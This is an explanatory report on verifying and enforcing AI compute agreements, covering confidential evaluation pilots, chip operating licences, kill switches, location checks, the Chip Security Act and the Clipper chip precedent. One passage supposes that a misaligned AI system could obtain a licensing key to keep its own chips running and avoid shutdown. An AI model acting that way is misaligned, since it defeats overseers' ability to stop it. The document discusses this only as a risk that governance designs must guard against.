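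Modern versions can replace the conversation with a file that anyone can check. An AI developer would first publish a commitment to its model weights. The developer and the verifier would then agree on a computation, such as running the model on a list of questions and counting the safe answers. The developer's software would translate the computation into a very large set of equations that hold only if every step is correct, then produce a proof that the committed weights satisfy them. The verifier would check the proof on its own computer, without the weights ever leaving the developer's site.

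This method requires the two sides to trust the mathematics and the software, but not a chipmaker's keys or guards. Some types of proof also need an initial setup in which the participants generate secret numbers and then destroy them. Anyone who kept all the numbers could forge proofs.

Researchers have produced proofs that a neural network gave a particular output, but generating a proof commonly takes thousands of times as much computing as the original task. Even at a ratio of 1,000, proving a one-month training run would occupy the same chips for more than 80 years. Developers also normally have to know the test to generate the proof, so the method does not suit questions that must stay secret from them.

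Harack and colleagues point out that verifiable computing, a family of methods for proving that a computer did a particular piece of work, does not rule out that the developer also did other work. Zero-knowledge proofs, which belong to this family, could confirm facts about a declared model, but the verifier would still need other ways to look for undeclared work.

### Hidden functions in taps and sensors

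Network taps and analog sensors could help find undeclared work, but they would have to be installed inside the inspected party's data centres. A power sensor, for example, might secretly contain a radio transmitter or a circuit that damages nearby equipment on command.

Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same device design, keep it as simple as possible, and publish it so that outside experts can look for flaws. The inspected party would supervise manufacture and assembly, scan the finished devices and take a random sample apart. It would also restrict what the devices could send out, often by keeping them off the internet, so that a hidden spying function could not easily transmit what it had collected. Because the inspected party might alter a sensor to conceal a violation, the verifier could use suppliers it trusts and put each device in a case that would reveal tampering.

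Simplicity matters because nobody can fully inspect an advanced chip and then use it. These chips have tens of billions of transistors spread across dozens of layers. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them all without destroying the chip, and no way to prove that two chips are identical. Inspectors can reliably image simpler, single-layer chips with larger features, which would be adequate for many sensors. A tap on the fastest connections between AI chips may need more advanced hardware, though they leave open whether slower, more trustworthy hardware could work.

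Random teardowns work well against widespread tampering. If a fraction *p* of the devices contains a hidden function and the inspected party takes apart *n* of them at random, its chance of missing every altered device is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, if 10,000 devices in a system of one million were altered (1 per cent), 300 teardowns would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing them all, and so about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

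This assumes the sample is random and the examiners recognise every alteration in the devices they open. If they recognised only half of the alterations, their chance of missing the plot would rise to about 22 per cent.

Sampling is much less useful when few devices are altered. If 0.1 per cent were altered, 300 teardowns would have about a 74 per cent chance of missing them all, and the inspected party would need about 3,000 to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. A single altered device among a million would almost certainly go undetected. Harack and colleagues warn that one may be enough in some systems, for example if it gave an outsider access to unencrypted data inside a group of linked AI chips. Limits on communication help because they apply to every device, including those nobody takes apart.

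Even a device without hidden functions can reveal too much through its ordinary readings. Harack and colleagues say that very detailed power measurements can leak data from a computation under certain conditions, while aggregate figures do not pose the same danger. They also suggest installing two or three independently designed monitoring systems, one of them perhaps from a neutral party, and raising an alarm if their commitments disagree. This would help expose false records, but each extra device would also need vetting for hidden spying functions.

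### Trials of confidential evaluation

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the 2024 pilot by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The participants used stand-ins rather than their real secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, and the institute supplied five rows of a biology dataset. The researcher running the evaluation could write the code using dummy versions of the model and data. After each organisation had reviewed and approved the code, an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud ran it on GPT-2 and the five rows.

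The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. Most of the rest was spent preparing the computation and agreeing to it. Participants encountered a lot of technical detail and wanted something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser. The complexity affects security as well as convenience, because someone who approves code without understanding it has to trust whoever wrote it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) also argues that routine outside scrutiny will require simpler procedures as well as technology that works at scale.

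The rehearsal left the model's architecture visible to the outside researcher. It also protected no real secrets and so missed the central milestone, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges.

Google DeepMind announced a more realistic trial in August 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that it was the first evaluation of its kind on a proprietary, frontier-class model. Two outside organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unpublished questions from a safety benchmark developed by the consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in Singapore's context. The tests ran in enclaves on Google's cloud, and AVERI's ran on an H100 chip.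 According to OpenMined, neither organisation could see the model weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the model's answers.

The organisations wanted to stop test questions from leaking into training data. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models. Google says its contracts and no-logging rules had already kept outside questions confidential, but an evaluator had to trust the company on this.

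The 2026 trial shows that a large AI company can accept this method for one of its commercial models. It is weaker evidence that the method would withstand an attack, because everyone involved wanted the test to succeed and the reports that it preserved confidentiality come from the participants. Google both owned the model and ran the cloud, so the evaluators' protection depended heavily on the chipmakers not helping Google.

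The trial measured only how one model responded to a set of questions. Verifying an international agreement would also require ruling out undeclared work. Larger tests would need many linked chips, and the 2024 team warned that communication between those chips could leak information about the model. NIST, the US standards agency, plans to use OpenMined's software for the narrower task of confidential evaluation and to draw on the results in developing voluntary standards.

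### Weak chips and unsolved protocols

Confidential computing protects cloud customers from the company that operates the computers. In an international agreement, the operator might be a state with a strong motive to break the protection and years of physical access to the chips. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not intend the confidential-computing features in its H100 generation of chips to resist sophisticated physical attacks. In 2025, academic researchers publicly demonstrated several attacks that defeated confidential computing on recent server processors.

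Chip companies could do more to find such weaknesses. Hardware-security academics told Baker and colleagues that these companies rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products. At the time of that study, Nvidia had no programme to reward people who reported flaws. Companies with such programmes rarely offered more than $100,000, even for critical hardware flaws, and a hostile state could easily pay more.

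Manufacturers can correct some weaknesses with software updates, but not those built into the hardware. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Security can improve, though. Public methods for bypassing the iPhone's restrictions were common in the early 2010s and now work only on phones that have gone years without an update.

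The supply chain creates a separate problem, because a US–China agreement might require each side to trust chips that the other had designed or made. Supervising their manufacture could provide some assurance, but it would expose the trade secrets of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and their governments would probably object. The two sides could more easily build simple monitoring devices together on older production lines. Harack and colleagues think this might take as little as several months of focused work.

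Even with secure devices, verifiers would need reliable ways to interpret what the devices recorded. Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems. Nobody has a complete method for using intercepted traffic to show that a cluster ran only its declared work. A developer might disguise model weights so that logging software failed to recognise them, or invent a training record that passed a partial re-run. AI systems that use the internet while they work are especially difficult to verify, because outside tools can carry data in and out of the monitored area. Harack and colleagues think this problem may be impossible to solve.

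Stronger confidentiality would also not stop a government from asking improper questions. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that using these technologies carelessly could increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activity. Secret tests make such abuse harder to detect. If an official replaced a search for biological data with one for political writing, the company would see only that its records had passed or failed. Harack and colleagues propose "meta-evaluations", which would check that a secret test does what its author claims, but they accept that these may never be perfect.

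## Chips that need permission to run

A government that misuses a confidential test still has to act on the result, but if chips need the verifier's approval to keep working, the result takes effect automatically. In one design outlined by Baker and colleagues, AI chips would sign certificates describing their work, the verifier would check them and send back signed confirmations, and any chip that stopped receiving confirmations would slow down. A secret data centre would soon become useless, because nobody would be confirming its chips. But whoever signed the confirmations could also withhold them for reasons unrelated to compliance.

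The chip has to depend on continued permission because a command to stop is unreliable. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the command. An owner who blocks a permission only stops their own chip from running. Expiring permissions are therefore effective for enforcement but also easy to abuse, since an official can stop someone's computers by not renewing the permission.

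### How an operating licence works

Operating licences for AI chips are still a proposal, and O'Gara and colleagues describe research on them as nascent. They have a commercial relative in Intel On Demand, a deployed system in which customers buy licences to unlock certain chip functions. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, sets out a minimal version for AI chips. It would need only an update to the firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip, and would work as follows:

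1. **Request.** The owner sends the regulator the identity numbers of its chips, perhaps by email. The regulator may also ask where the chips are and what they are for.
2. **Signature.** If the regulator approves, it creates a small file for each chip. The file contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs it with a private key. The chip holds the matching public key, which can recognise the signature but cannot produce one.
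3. **Check.** The chip confirms the signature and its own identity number. It rejects any licence number that is not higher than the last one it used, so the owner cannot use a licence twice.
4. **Countdown.** The chip adds the allowance to a meter and works normally while the meter runs down. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week.
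5. **Expiry.** When the meter reaches zero, the chip looks for another licence. If it finds none, it stops computing. O'Gara and colleagues also describe a milder version, in which the chip would keep working at reduced capacity.

The owner can carry the licence files to the chips by hand, so the system would also work in a data centre with no internet connection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore presents licensing as a way for governments to pause chips even after they are in use.

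Petrie estimated in 2024 that a robust firmware version would take about six months to develop, and said that Nvidia's H100 chips appeared to have the necessary security features. Physical attacks could still defeat the firmware. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes building thousands of tiny locks into each chip, each controlling an essential operation. Each lock would generate a random number and accept only a licence issued for that number. Ten thousand locks would occupy about 0.5 per cent of a chip like the H100, and an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. The same protection would help an abusive regulator, because a country unfairly cut off by its supplier would find its chips as hard to unlock as a smuggler would.

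The locks could also be used for spying. Petrie notes that sending out the random numbers requires about 10 kilobytes of data, which may worry the operators of isolated data centres. Random numbers look much like encrypted data, so a hidden function could disguise stolen information as a licence request.

### Compliance locks and region locks

With an automatic compliance lock, each chip would check its own work against a rule, such as a maximum size for training runs, and block anything that broke it. No official would need to approve each chip. Because every chip would follow the same rule, nobody could use the lock against one company without rewriting the rule. Some designs divide that power among several states by requiring all of them to sign any change.

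Such a lock can only enforce rules that a machine can check. Aarne and Petrie give the example of using an AI model to search for weaknesses in a computer system, which is useful both to people defending the system and to people attacking it. The chip cannot distinguish between them. A trusted third party could supply the missing context, but Aarne and Petrie observe that this party would then have the power to approve or block particular users. Adding a third party can therefore bring back the discretion that the automatic lock was supposed to remove.

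A region lock depends on where the chip is. The chip would exchange messages with a landmark server at a known location and measure how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the server is nearby. Without one, the chip would stop or switch to a restricted mode. (Simpler location checks, which report a chip's position without locking it, are already in dispute for exported chips.)

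If the messages do not identify the chip, the owner of the landmark server cannot single out one company, but it can still turn off the server and stop every chip that relies on it. A government that did this at home would stop its supporters' chips along with its critics', which gives it some reason to hold back. A shutdown would do much less harm to a foreign government that owned the server.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that chips could trust landmarks belonging to several states, so that no single state could disable the chips. It also concedes that anonymity might not protect chips, because a landmark's owner could answer only those that identified themselves. O'Gara and colleagues warn that outsiders could disable landmark servers by flooding them with traffic, and recommend having many well-protected servers.

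### How governments could misuse licences

No licensing scheme is in operation, so there is no record of abuse, but the designs make several kinds possible. If every device needed a licence from the local government, officials could single out individual users. For example, if an opposition newspaper used its own AI chips to search leaked documents, the regulator could leave its licence renewal "under review" until after an election. Even if the newspaper eventually won in court, it could have been unable to use the chips in the weeks before the vote.

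Most organisations rent their chips, which makes it harder to single one out. An official would have to put pressure on its cloud provider, for instance by threatening the licences of a whole data centre unless the provider dropped that customer. This would be unnecessary if licences permitted only particular models or tasks, as Petrie (2025) suggests future versions could. A regulator could then block a dangerous model without interrupting other work, but could also block a political campaign's model.

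Countries that import their chips face pressure from abroad. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that remote shutdown and region locks would concentrate control in a few chip-producing states, at present mainly the United States. An export ban stops future deliveries, but a licence also gives the supplier power over chips that an ally has already bought and relies on. The supplier might not need to make an open threat. If it began renewing licences for only a week at a time during a trade dispute, the ally would understand that the next renewal could be refused.

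*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal to require continuous licensing of the chips used for certain frontier models, with location checks to detect unauthorised use abroad. It argues that the main obstacle to such controls is getting countries to adopt them, not engineering them. Importers that feared being cut off would have good reason to look for other suppliers, and each importer that found one would weaken the licensing scheme.

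The most dangerous use would be against a rival during a crisis. Aarne and Petrie consider an arrangement in which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing. They expect the blocs to use this power mainly for bargaining. For example, a state that was falling behind could persuade the leading state to slow down or share its technology. But a government that expected its rival to stop issuing licences would have a reason to stop issuing its own first, or to break the locks on its chips in advance.

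Longer licences would make a sudden shutdown less damaging. If licences lasted a week and expired on staggered dates, refusing to renew them would stop half the chips in three and a half days and all of them in seven. With 90-day licences, only about 8 per cent would stop in the first week, which would leave time to negotiate, but a genuine violator could also keep its chips running for up to three months. Stockpiling licences involves the same trade-off. It would be a sensible precaution for a country worried about blackmail, but Petrie (2024) treats it as a form of evasion and suggests that regulators demand proof that owners have used their old licences before issuing more.

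### Stolen and destroyed keys

Anyone who stole the regulator's private key could sign an unlimited number of valid licences. The thief could use these to run chips but not to stop them, so the theft would mainly help smugglers and states hiding a violation. If an attacker instead deleted every copy of the key, nobody could sign new licences and, as Petrie warns, the chips would be permanently disabled. He recommends keeping encrypted backups in different places, which protects against destruction but also gives a thief more places to try.

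In Petrie's 2025 design, the public key is part of the chip's circuitry, so nobody can quietly replace it, even if the matching private key is stolen. If that private key alone were enough to approve a licence, every chip built with the public key would accept forged licences for as long as it worked. Petrie therefore suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several organisations to sign each licence.

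The chip manufacturer has a separate key for approving firmware. In the 2024 design, the firmware contains the regulator's public key, so a person with the manufacturer's key could write an update that removed the lock or put a different regulator in charge. An attacker might steal the manufacturer's key or persuade an employee to insert a weakness.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, warn that malicious actors or misaligned AI systems (those whose goals conflict with what people intend) could use a remote shutdown mechanism to disable or manipulate computing infrastructure. They say this could cause substantial financial losses and, in some situations, endanger people. An attacker could disable chips without a key by blocking the licensing service, or by falsifying inspection results so that an honest regulator refused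 to renew their licenses. A misaligned AI system that obtained a key could license the chips it was running on and so avoid being shut down. Intrusions by AI agents in 2026 make the warning somewhat more credible, although breaking into a company's network does not prove that agents could defeat a well-guarded licensing system.

### How many states should have to agree

Dividing the power to issue licences is the most obvious safeguard against both theft and abuse. Suppose *n* authorities each hold a key and a licence needs signatures from *k* of them. A thief would have to steal *k* keys to forge a licence, and *n* − *k* + 1 authorities would have to refuse before a chip stopped. Making one of these harder makes the other easier. With nine authorities, the choices include:

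| Signatures required | Keys needed to forge a licence | Refusals needed to stop a chip |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1 | 9 |
| A majority | 5 | 5 |
| Two-thirds | 6 | 4 |
| All nine | 9 | 1 |

Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a licence from any one of a set of major states, so that devices would stop only if all of them refused. This would protect an importing country, which could turn to another issuer if its usual supplier cut it off. But it would equally protect a state secretly training a banned model, which would need only one lenient issuer. If that state belonged to the set, it could sign its own licences, and the major states are the most likely both to issue licences and to run the largest AI projects.

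If every authority had to sign, a violator couldn't turn to another authority for permission, but any one authority could shut down everyone. A majority or two-thirds rule is a reasonable compromise among many independent states, but no such compromise is possible between two rival blocs. Either each bloc can license itself, which leaves no enforcement between them, or both must sign, which lets each shut down the other.

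Hidden flaws could undermine any of these arrangements. Aarne and Petrie warn that if one bloc designed the security processor for another's chips, it might build in a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict those chips unexpectedly. They suggest pairing two processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could then secretly approve forbidden work, but either could stop the device by making its own processor produce a different output.

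Designers could also reduce the harm from a refusal. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a baseline ruleset could let a chip without a licence do any work in a small enough cluster, and run AI models that an authority had already confirmed to be safe. A hospital could then keep using an approved diagnostic model during a dispute. A laboratory training a new model would still have to stop, so the baseline would reduce harm to the public but leave a rival with leverage over AI development.

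### Licences the verifier can see but not veto

Baker and colleagues outline an arrangement that would avoid giving the verifier this leverage, in which the inspected party licenses its own chips. The verifier would know which chips issued the licences and would monitor all communication with them, through a network tap or by controlling physical access. A chip hidden in a secret data centre would still need a licence, and its request would have to pass through the monitored chips. The verifier would therefore learn of any licences that the declared data centres could not account for, but would be unable to refuse them.

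This works well against the abuses that states fear from one another. A foreign verifier could not shut down a rival's chips during a crisis or pressure an ally by delaying renewals. It could still sabotage the licensing chips, leaving the inspected party unable to license anything. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping backup licensing chips in highly secure locations, where the verifier could confirm that they were present and not in secret use.

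The drawback is that a violation could continue after the verifier discovered it. Other states would have to respond with diplomacy, sanctions or force, as they would under an agreement without licences. The arrangement also doesn't protect companies or newspapers from their own government, which might control the licensing chips and could refuse them a licence even with the foreign verifier watching.

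### Missing chips and the case for accepting the risk

A state could move some of its chips to a secret data centre and claim to have lost them. Some chips do go missing, so the excuse might be plausible. Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem". A device that only verifies cannot solve it, since a state that has hidden a chip can also refuse to provide reports from it. Licensing can solve it without anyone finding the chip, because if other states could confirm that the chip had received no licences, they could be confident that it was not running.

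A licence is itself proof that someone issued it, but proving that nobody issued one is difficult because it requires a complete record of what the signing keys have signed. Baker and colleagues' monitored licensing chips could provide such a record, as long as no other copy of the keys existed.

Dealing with missing chips requires much less power than a general off-switch would give whoever controlled it. An agreement could allow permission to run to be refused only for chips that their owner had reported lost or that inspectors had failed to find. If an inspector falsely reported a chip missing, the owner could disprove the report by producing the chip. Petrie proposes a similar response to smuggling within a single country, where a regulator would stop licensing any chips it found missing during a random inspection.

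The case for a broader power depends on how dangerous AI might become and how quickly. Petrie imagines a leading laboratory discovering that a common way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems that can create biological weapons. Governments might then need to stop that work within days, including on chips they could not locate. Withholding licences would be less destructive than bombing a data centre and easier to reverse. Even without an emergency, Petrie expects that licensing could let companies sell chips to customers whom export rules now exclude, because the seller's government could disable the chips later.

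Sastry and colleagues say remote enforcement may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high, and that it should focus on cases where speed is especially valuable. They compare a version needing several parties' approval to the locks on nuclear weapons, which require more than one authorised person to release them. The comparison supports sharing control, but a mistaken refusal to license a chip stops ordinary work, whereas a nuclear lock that stays closed in peacetime prevents an act that almost nobody wants.

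Even if governments reserved this power for emergencies, the danger would exist before one occurred. New hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to displace older chips, so governments would have to add built-in locks before a crisis. A firmware lock might be ready sooner, but it would be easier to break. O'Gara and colleagues favour developing the tools early and letting governments decide later whether to use them. Chip owners would then have to trust whoever held the keys to leave the locks inactive for years.

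## The dispute over location checks in exported AI chips

Chips that stop working without a licence are still only a proposal, but the United States is close to adopting a simpler control. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require evidence that exported AI chips have not been diverted to China or another forbidden destination. One way to provide this evidence is to check each chip's location over the internet. The bill's sponsors want to catch smugglers, but China's internet regulator has cited American plans for chip tracking as a reason to suspect that chips made by Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, contain hidden controls.

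Smugglers usually use a shell company to import chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, then relabel them and send them to China, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Some shipments contain a handful of chips and others 10,000. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that in March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China.

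### What a 10-millisecond reply proves

Location checks can use the same kind of landmark server as region locks, except that the server times the chip's reply. It sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip returns a signature that identifies it. The server then calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered:

*d* ≤ *vt*/2

Here *d* is the distance to the chip, *v* is the speed of the signal and *t* is the round-trip time. Light travels at about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum and about 200,000 km per second in glass fibre. A 10-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within 1,500 km of the server, or within about 1,000 km if the signal went through fibre. A cautious verifier would use the larger figure, because someone cheating could send the signal by radio, which is faster than fibre.

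The result is a maximum distance, not a position. Cables rarely run straight and equipment adds delay, so a chip that takes 10 milliseconds to reply may be only 200 km away. A server in Singapore could still use that reply to rule out mainland China, since even the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away. The same reply would be almost useless to a server in Hanoi, which is less than 150 km from the Chinese border. To rule out China, that server would need a reply in under a millisecond, including the time the chip took to produce the signature.

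A chip's owner can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. To make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore, a smuggler would have to extract its private key and install the key in another computer near the server. A congested network can also make an honest owner's chip look too far away. The server can reduce such errors by repeating the test and using the fastest reply. Some chips will never reply, because they are broken, cut off from the internet or in a smuggler's data centre. A missing reply gives investigators a reason to look for a chip but doesn't show where it is.

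The check also does not show what model or data is on the chip, or who is using it. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without moving them. The US Commerce Department addressed this separately with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

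Location data can still be sensitive. A chip's quick replies to several nearby servers could reveal which city it is in, although an export officer only needs to know the country. Repeated checks could also show when an owner moved a large group of chips or took them offline.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the original Senate bill, the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), in May 2025. Its House sponsors later made it more flexible. In June 2026 one of them, Representative Bill Huizenga, offered a revised version as an amendment to the annual defence bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The two texts differ most on tracking and shutdown:

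| Subject | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Location verification on every covered chip before export | Audits, attestations by a trusted company, delay-based checks or another approved method |
| Deadline | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Shutdown | Commerce must study ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips | No duty to require a kill switch or geofencing |
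| Checks on what chips compute | Commerce must study them | Not mentioned |
| Government record | Location and current end user of each exported chip | The same |
| Chips inside the United States | No location requirement | Expressly exempt |

Under the shutdown clause in the June text, the section may not be read as directing the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (a region lock). The clause does not forbid the Secretary to require one, and another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers, so a future Secretary could look for authority elsewhere in export law. The sponsors had still moved away from remote control since the 2025 bill, which would have made Commerce require any additional mechanism that its study found appropriate. That could have included a way to disable smuggled chips.

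The June text would not necessarily lead to electronic tracking either, because Commerce could accept regular audits, which would not require chips to send a signal. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a blogger with no legal background, points out that the word "periodic" does not guarantee surprise visits, and that an owner with advance notice could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived.

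The larger privacy risk comes from the government's record of chips. To compile it, Commerce could demand information from anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding or distributing an exported chip. The amendment requires the department to prioritise reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks, but only when it develops later, "enhanced" mechanisms. The amendment doesn't limit how long Commerce could keep the record or which other US agencies could use it. An ally might reasonably worry about a foreign government holding a list of its AI data centres and their users, for the same reasons that any list of declared sites is sensitive.

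The Commerce Department would have few people to run the program. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the version a House committee approved in March would require ten full-time employees and cost $12 million through 2031. An office of that size would have to rely heavily on reports from chip companies and their customers.

The House passed its defence bill without comparable chip provisions, according to Kasanmascheff, but senators sought to include them in the final package. Pressure grew in the autumn. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a New York Times report that US intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export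 controls in defense bill* (2026), China's foreign ministry called the espionage allegations unfounded, and the Trump administration had not endorsed the chip bills.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the Act to the final defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed. People familiar with the talks told Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that negotiators had made few changes to the Act. As of 4 December, Congress had not released or passed the final bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but its wording on shutdown and privacy could still differ from the June text.

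### China's questions about the H20

The H20 is a less powerful AI chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export limits. The US government restricted its sale in April 2025 and relented in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors (hidden ways to access or control a system) in the chip and to submit supporting documents. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. It also claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature.

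Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In August a social-media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster claimed that a hardware backdoor could let someone shut down an H20 remotely. Neither the regulator nor the account published code, test results or an analysis of the chip to support the accusation.

The regulator mostly cited American debate about what chips should do in future, which is poor evidence of what the H20 already did. If Nvidia's chips had contained a working tracker under US control, Congress would have had less need for a law requiring one. Chinese officials could still reasonably fear that location tracking would lead to remote deactivation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location reports could let authorities find chips in countries under export controls and deactivate them.

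Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert. Some were in the packaging and others were inside the servers. The trackers show that US officials are willing to track equipment without telling the buyer, but they were separate devices, so they are not evidence that any chip has a backdoor.

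China then put commercial pressure on Nvidia. In August 2025, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip. By late 2026, according to Eastland, Nvidia had stopped selling China the H200, a more powerful chip that Washington had allowed case by case. Nvidia told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

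China's accusations may also have served its industrial policy. The regulator could discourage purchases of American chips without proving that they contained a backdoor, which would help domestic suppliers such as Huawei whether or not the accusations were true.

### Nvidia's objections and its own tracking software

Nvidia set out its case against remote controls on 5 August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber. He argued that a kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states could exploit, and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. He accepted software that helps people find a lost phone, because they choose to use it and control it themselves.

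This argument is strong against remote shutdown but weaker against a location check, which leaves the chip running whatever the result. A check does require software that responds to outside messages, and that software could contain flaws, but an attacker who only falsified a location report would do much less damage than one who shut down a data centre.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, also argued that tracking may not work, calling the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had reacted in private with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not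 respond when the magazine asked it to confirm Foster's account.

By then Nvidia was already offering a tool called Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), customers install an open-source program on their servers. The program collects operating data without changing anything and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the tool can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. Older Hopper chips, including the H20, lack this feature.

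On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory outside the United States for "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in the Senate three days later. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool will help verify chips' identities and locations during US government inspections. It already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, but has not disclosed any penalties for refusing to comply.

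Nvidia has given few details of how the tool determines a chip's location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the tool uses communication delays and other server data, while TecnoAndroid says Nvidia has not specified the method it will use in audits. The number of chips covered shows how widely customers have installed the software, but not how well it catches smugglers, who would presumably leave it off their servers.

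The new requirement is compatible with Nvidia's opposition to kill switches if the software only reads data. It fits less well with Reber's emphasis on user choice, because foreign neoclouds must now install the program. They can inspect the code that runs on their own servers, but they have to trust Nvidia's account of what happens to the data afterwards. The US government could also order Nvidia, as an American company, to hand the data over.

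### The Clipper chip as a precedent

Reber's main historical example was the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in 1993. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed it to encrypt telephone calls while letting the police listen with legal authorisation. Each chip had its own secret key, and the government split a copy between two agencies so that neither could use it alone. At the start of a call, the chip sent a small packet containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Investigators who obtained both halves of the chip's key could open the packet and decrypt the conversation.

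In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to defeat the system. The receiving chip checked whether a packet was valid using a 16-bit checksum, with only 65,536 possible values. A caller could try random packets until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average with the equipment Blaze tested. The call would then go ahead with strong encryption, but the packet would be useless to the police. The public disliked the government's access, few private customers bought the chip, and the government abandoned the plan within a few years.

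The Clipper chip is comparable to AI chips with location checks in some respects. In both cases a government wanted hardware to serve its own purposes as well as the owner's, and foreign customers had little reason to welcome that. The NSA kept Clipper's encryption method secret, so buyers could not judge its security for themselves. Blaze's discovery also shows that a determined user may be able to bypass an expensive control with little effort. A smuggler who extracted a chip's private key would similarly bypass the location check.

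In other respects, Clipper was much more dangerous than a location check. Anyone who obtained its stored keys could read private conversations, whereas a location check gives nobody the key to a model or its data. Clipper also depended on a secret design, while engineers could publish the code for a location check. Clipper is therefore a better argument against a master key for shutting down chips than against a location check.

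Clipper is also weak evidence for Reber's claim that criminals would exploit official access, because the flaw Blaze found helped callers avoid surveillance but did not help outsiders listen in. Better evidence comes from Greece, where intruders took over the lawful wiretapping functions in Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges in 2004 and 2005 and monitored about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis describe the operation in *The Athens Affair* (2007).

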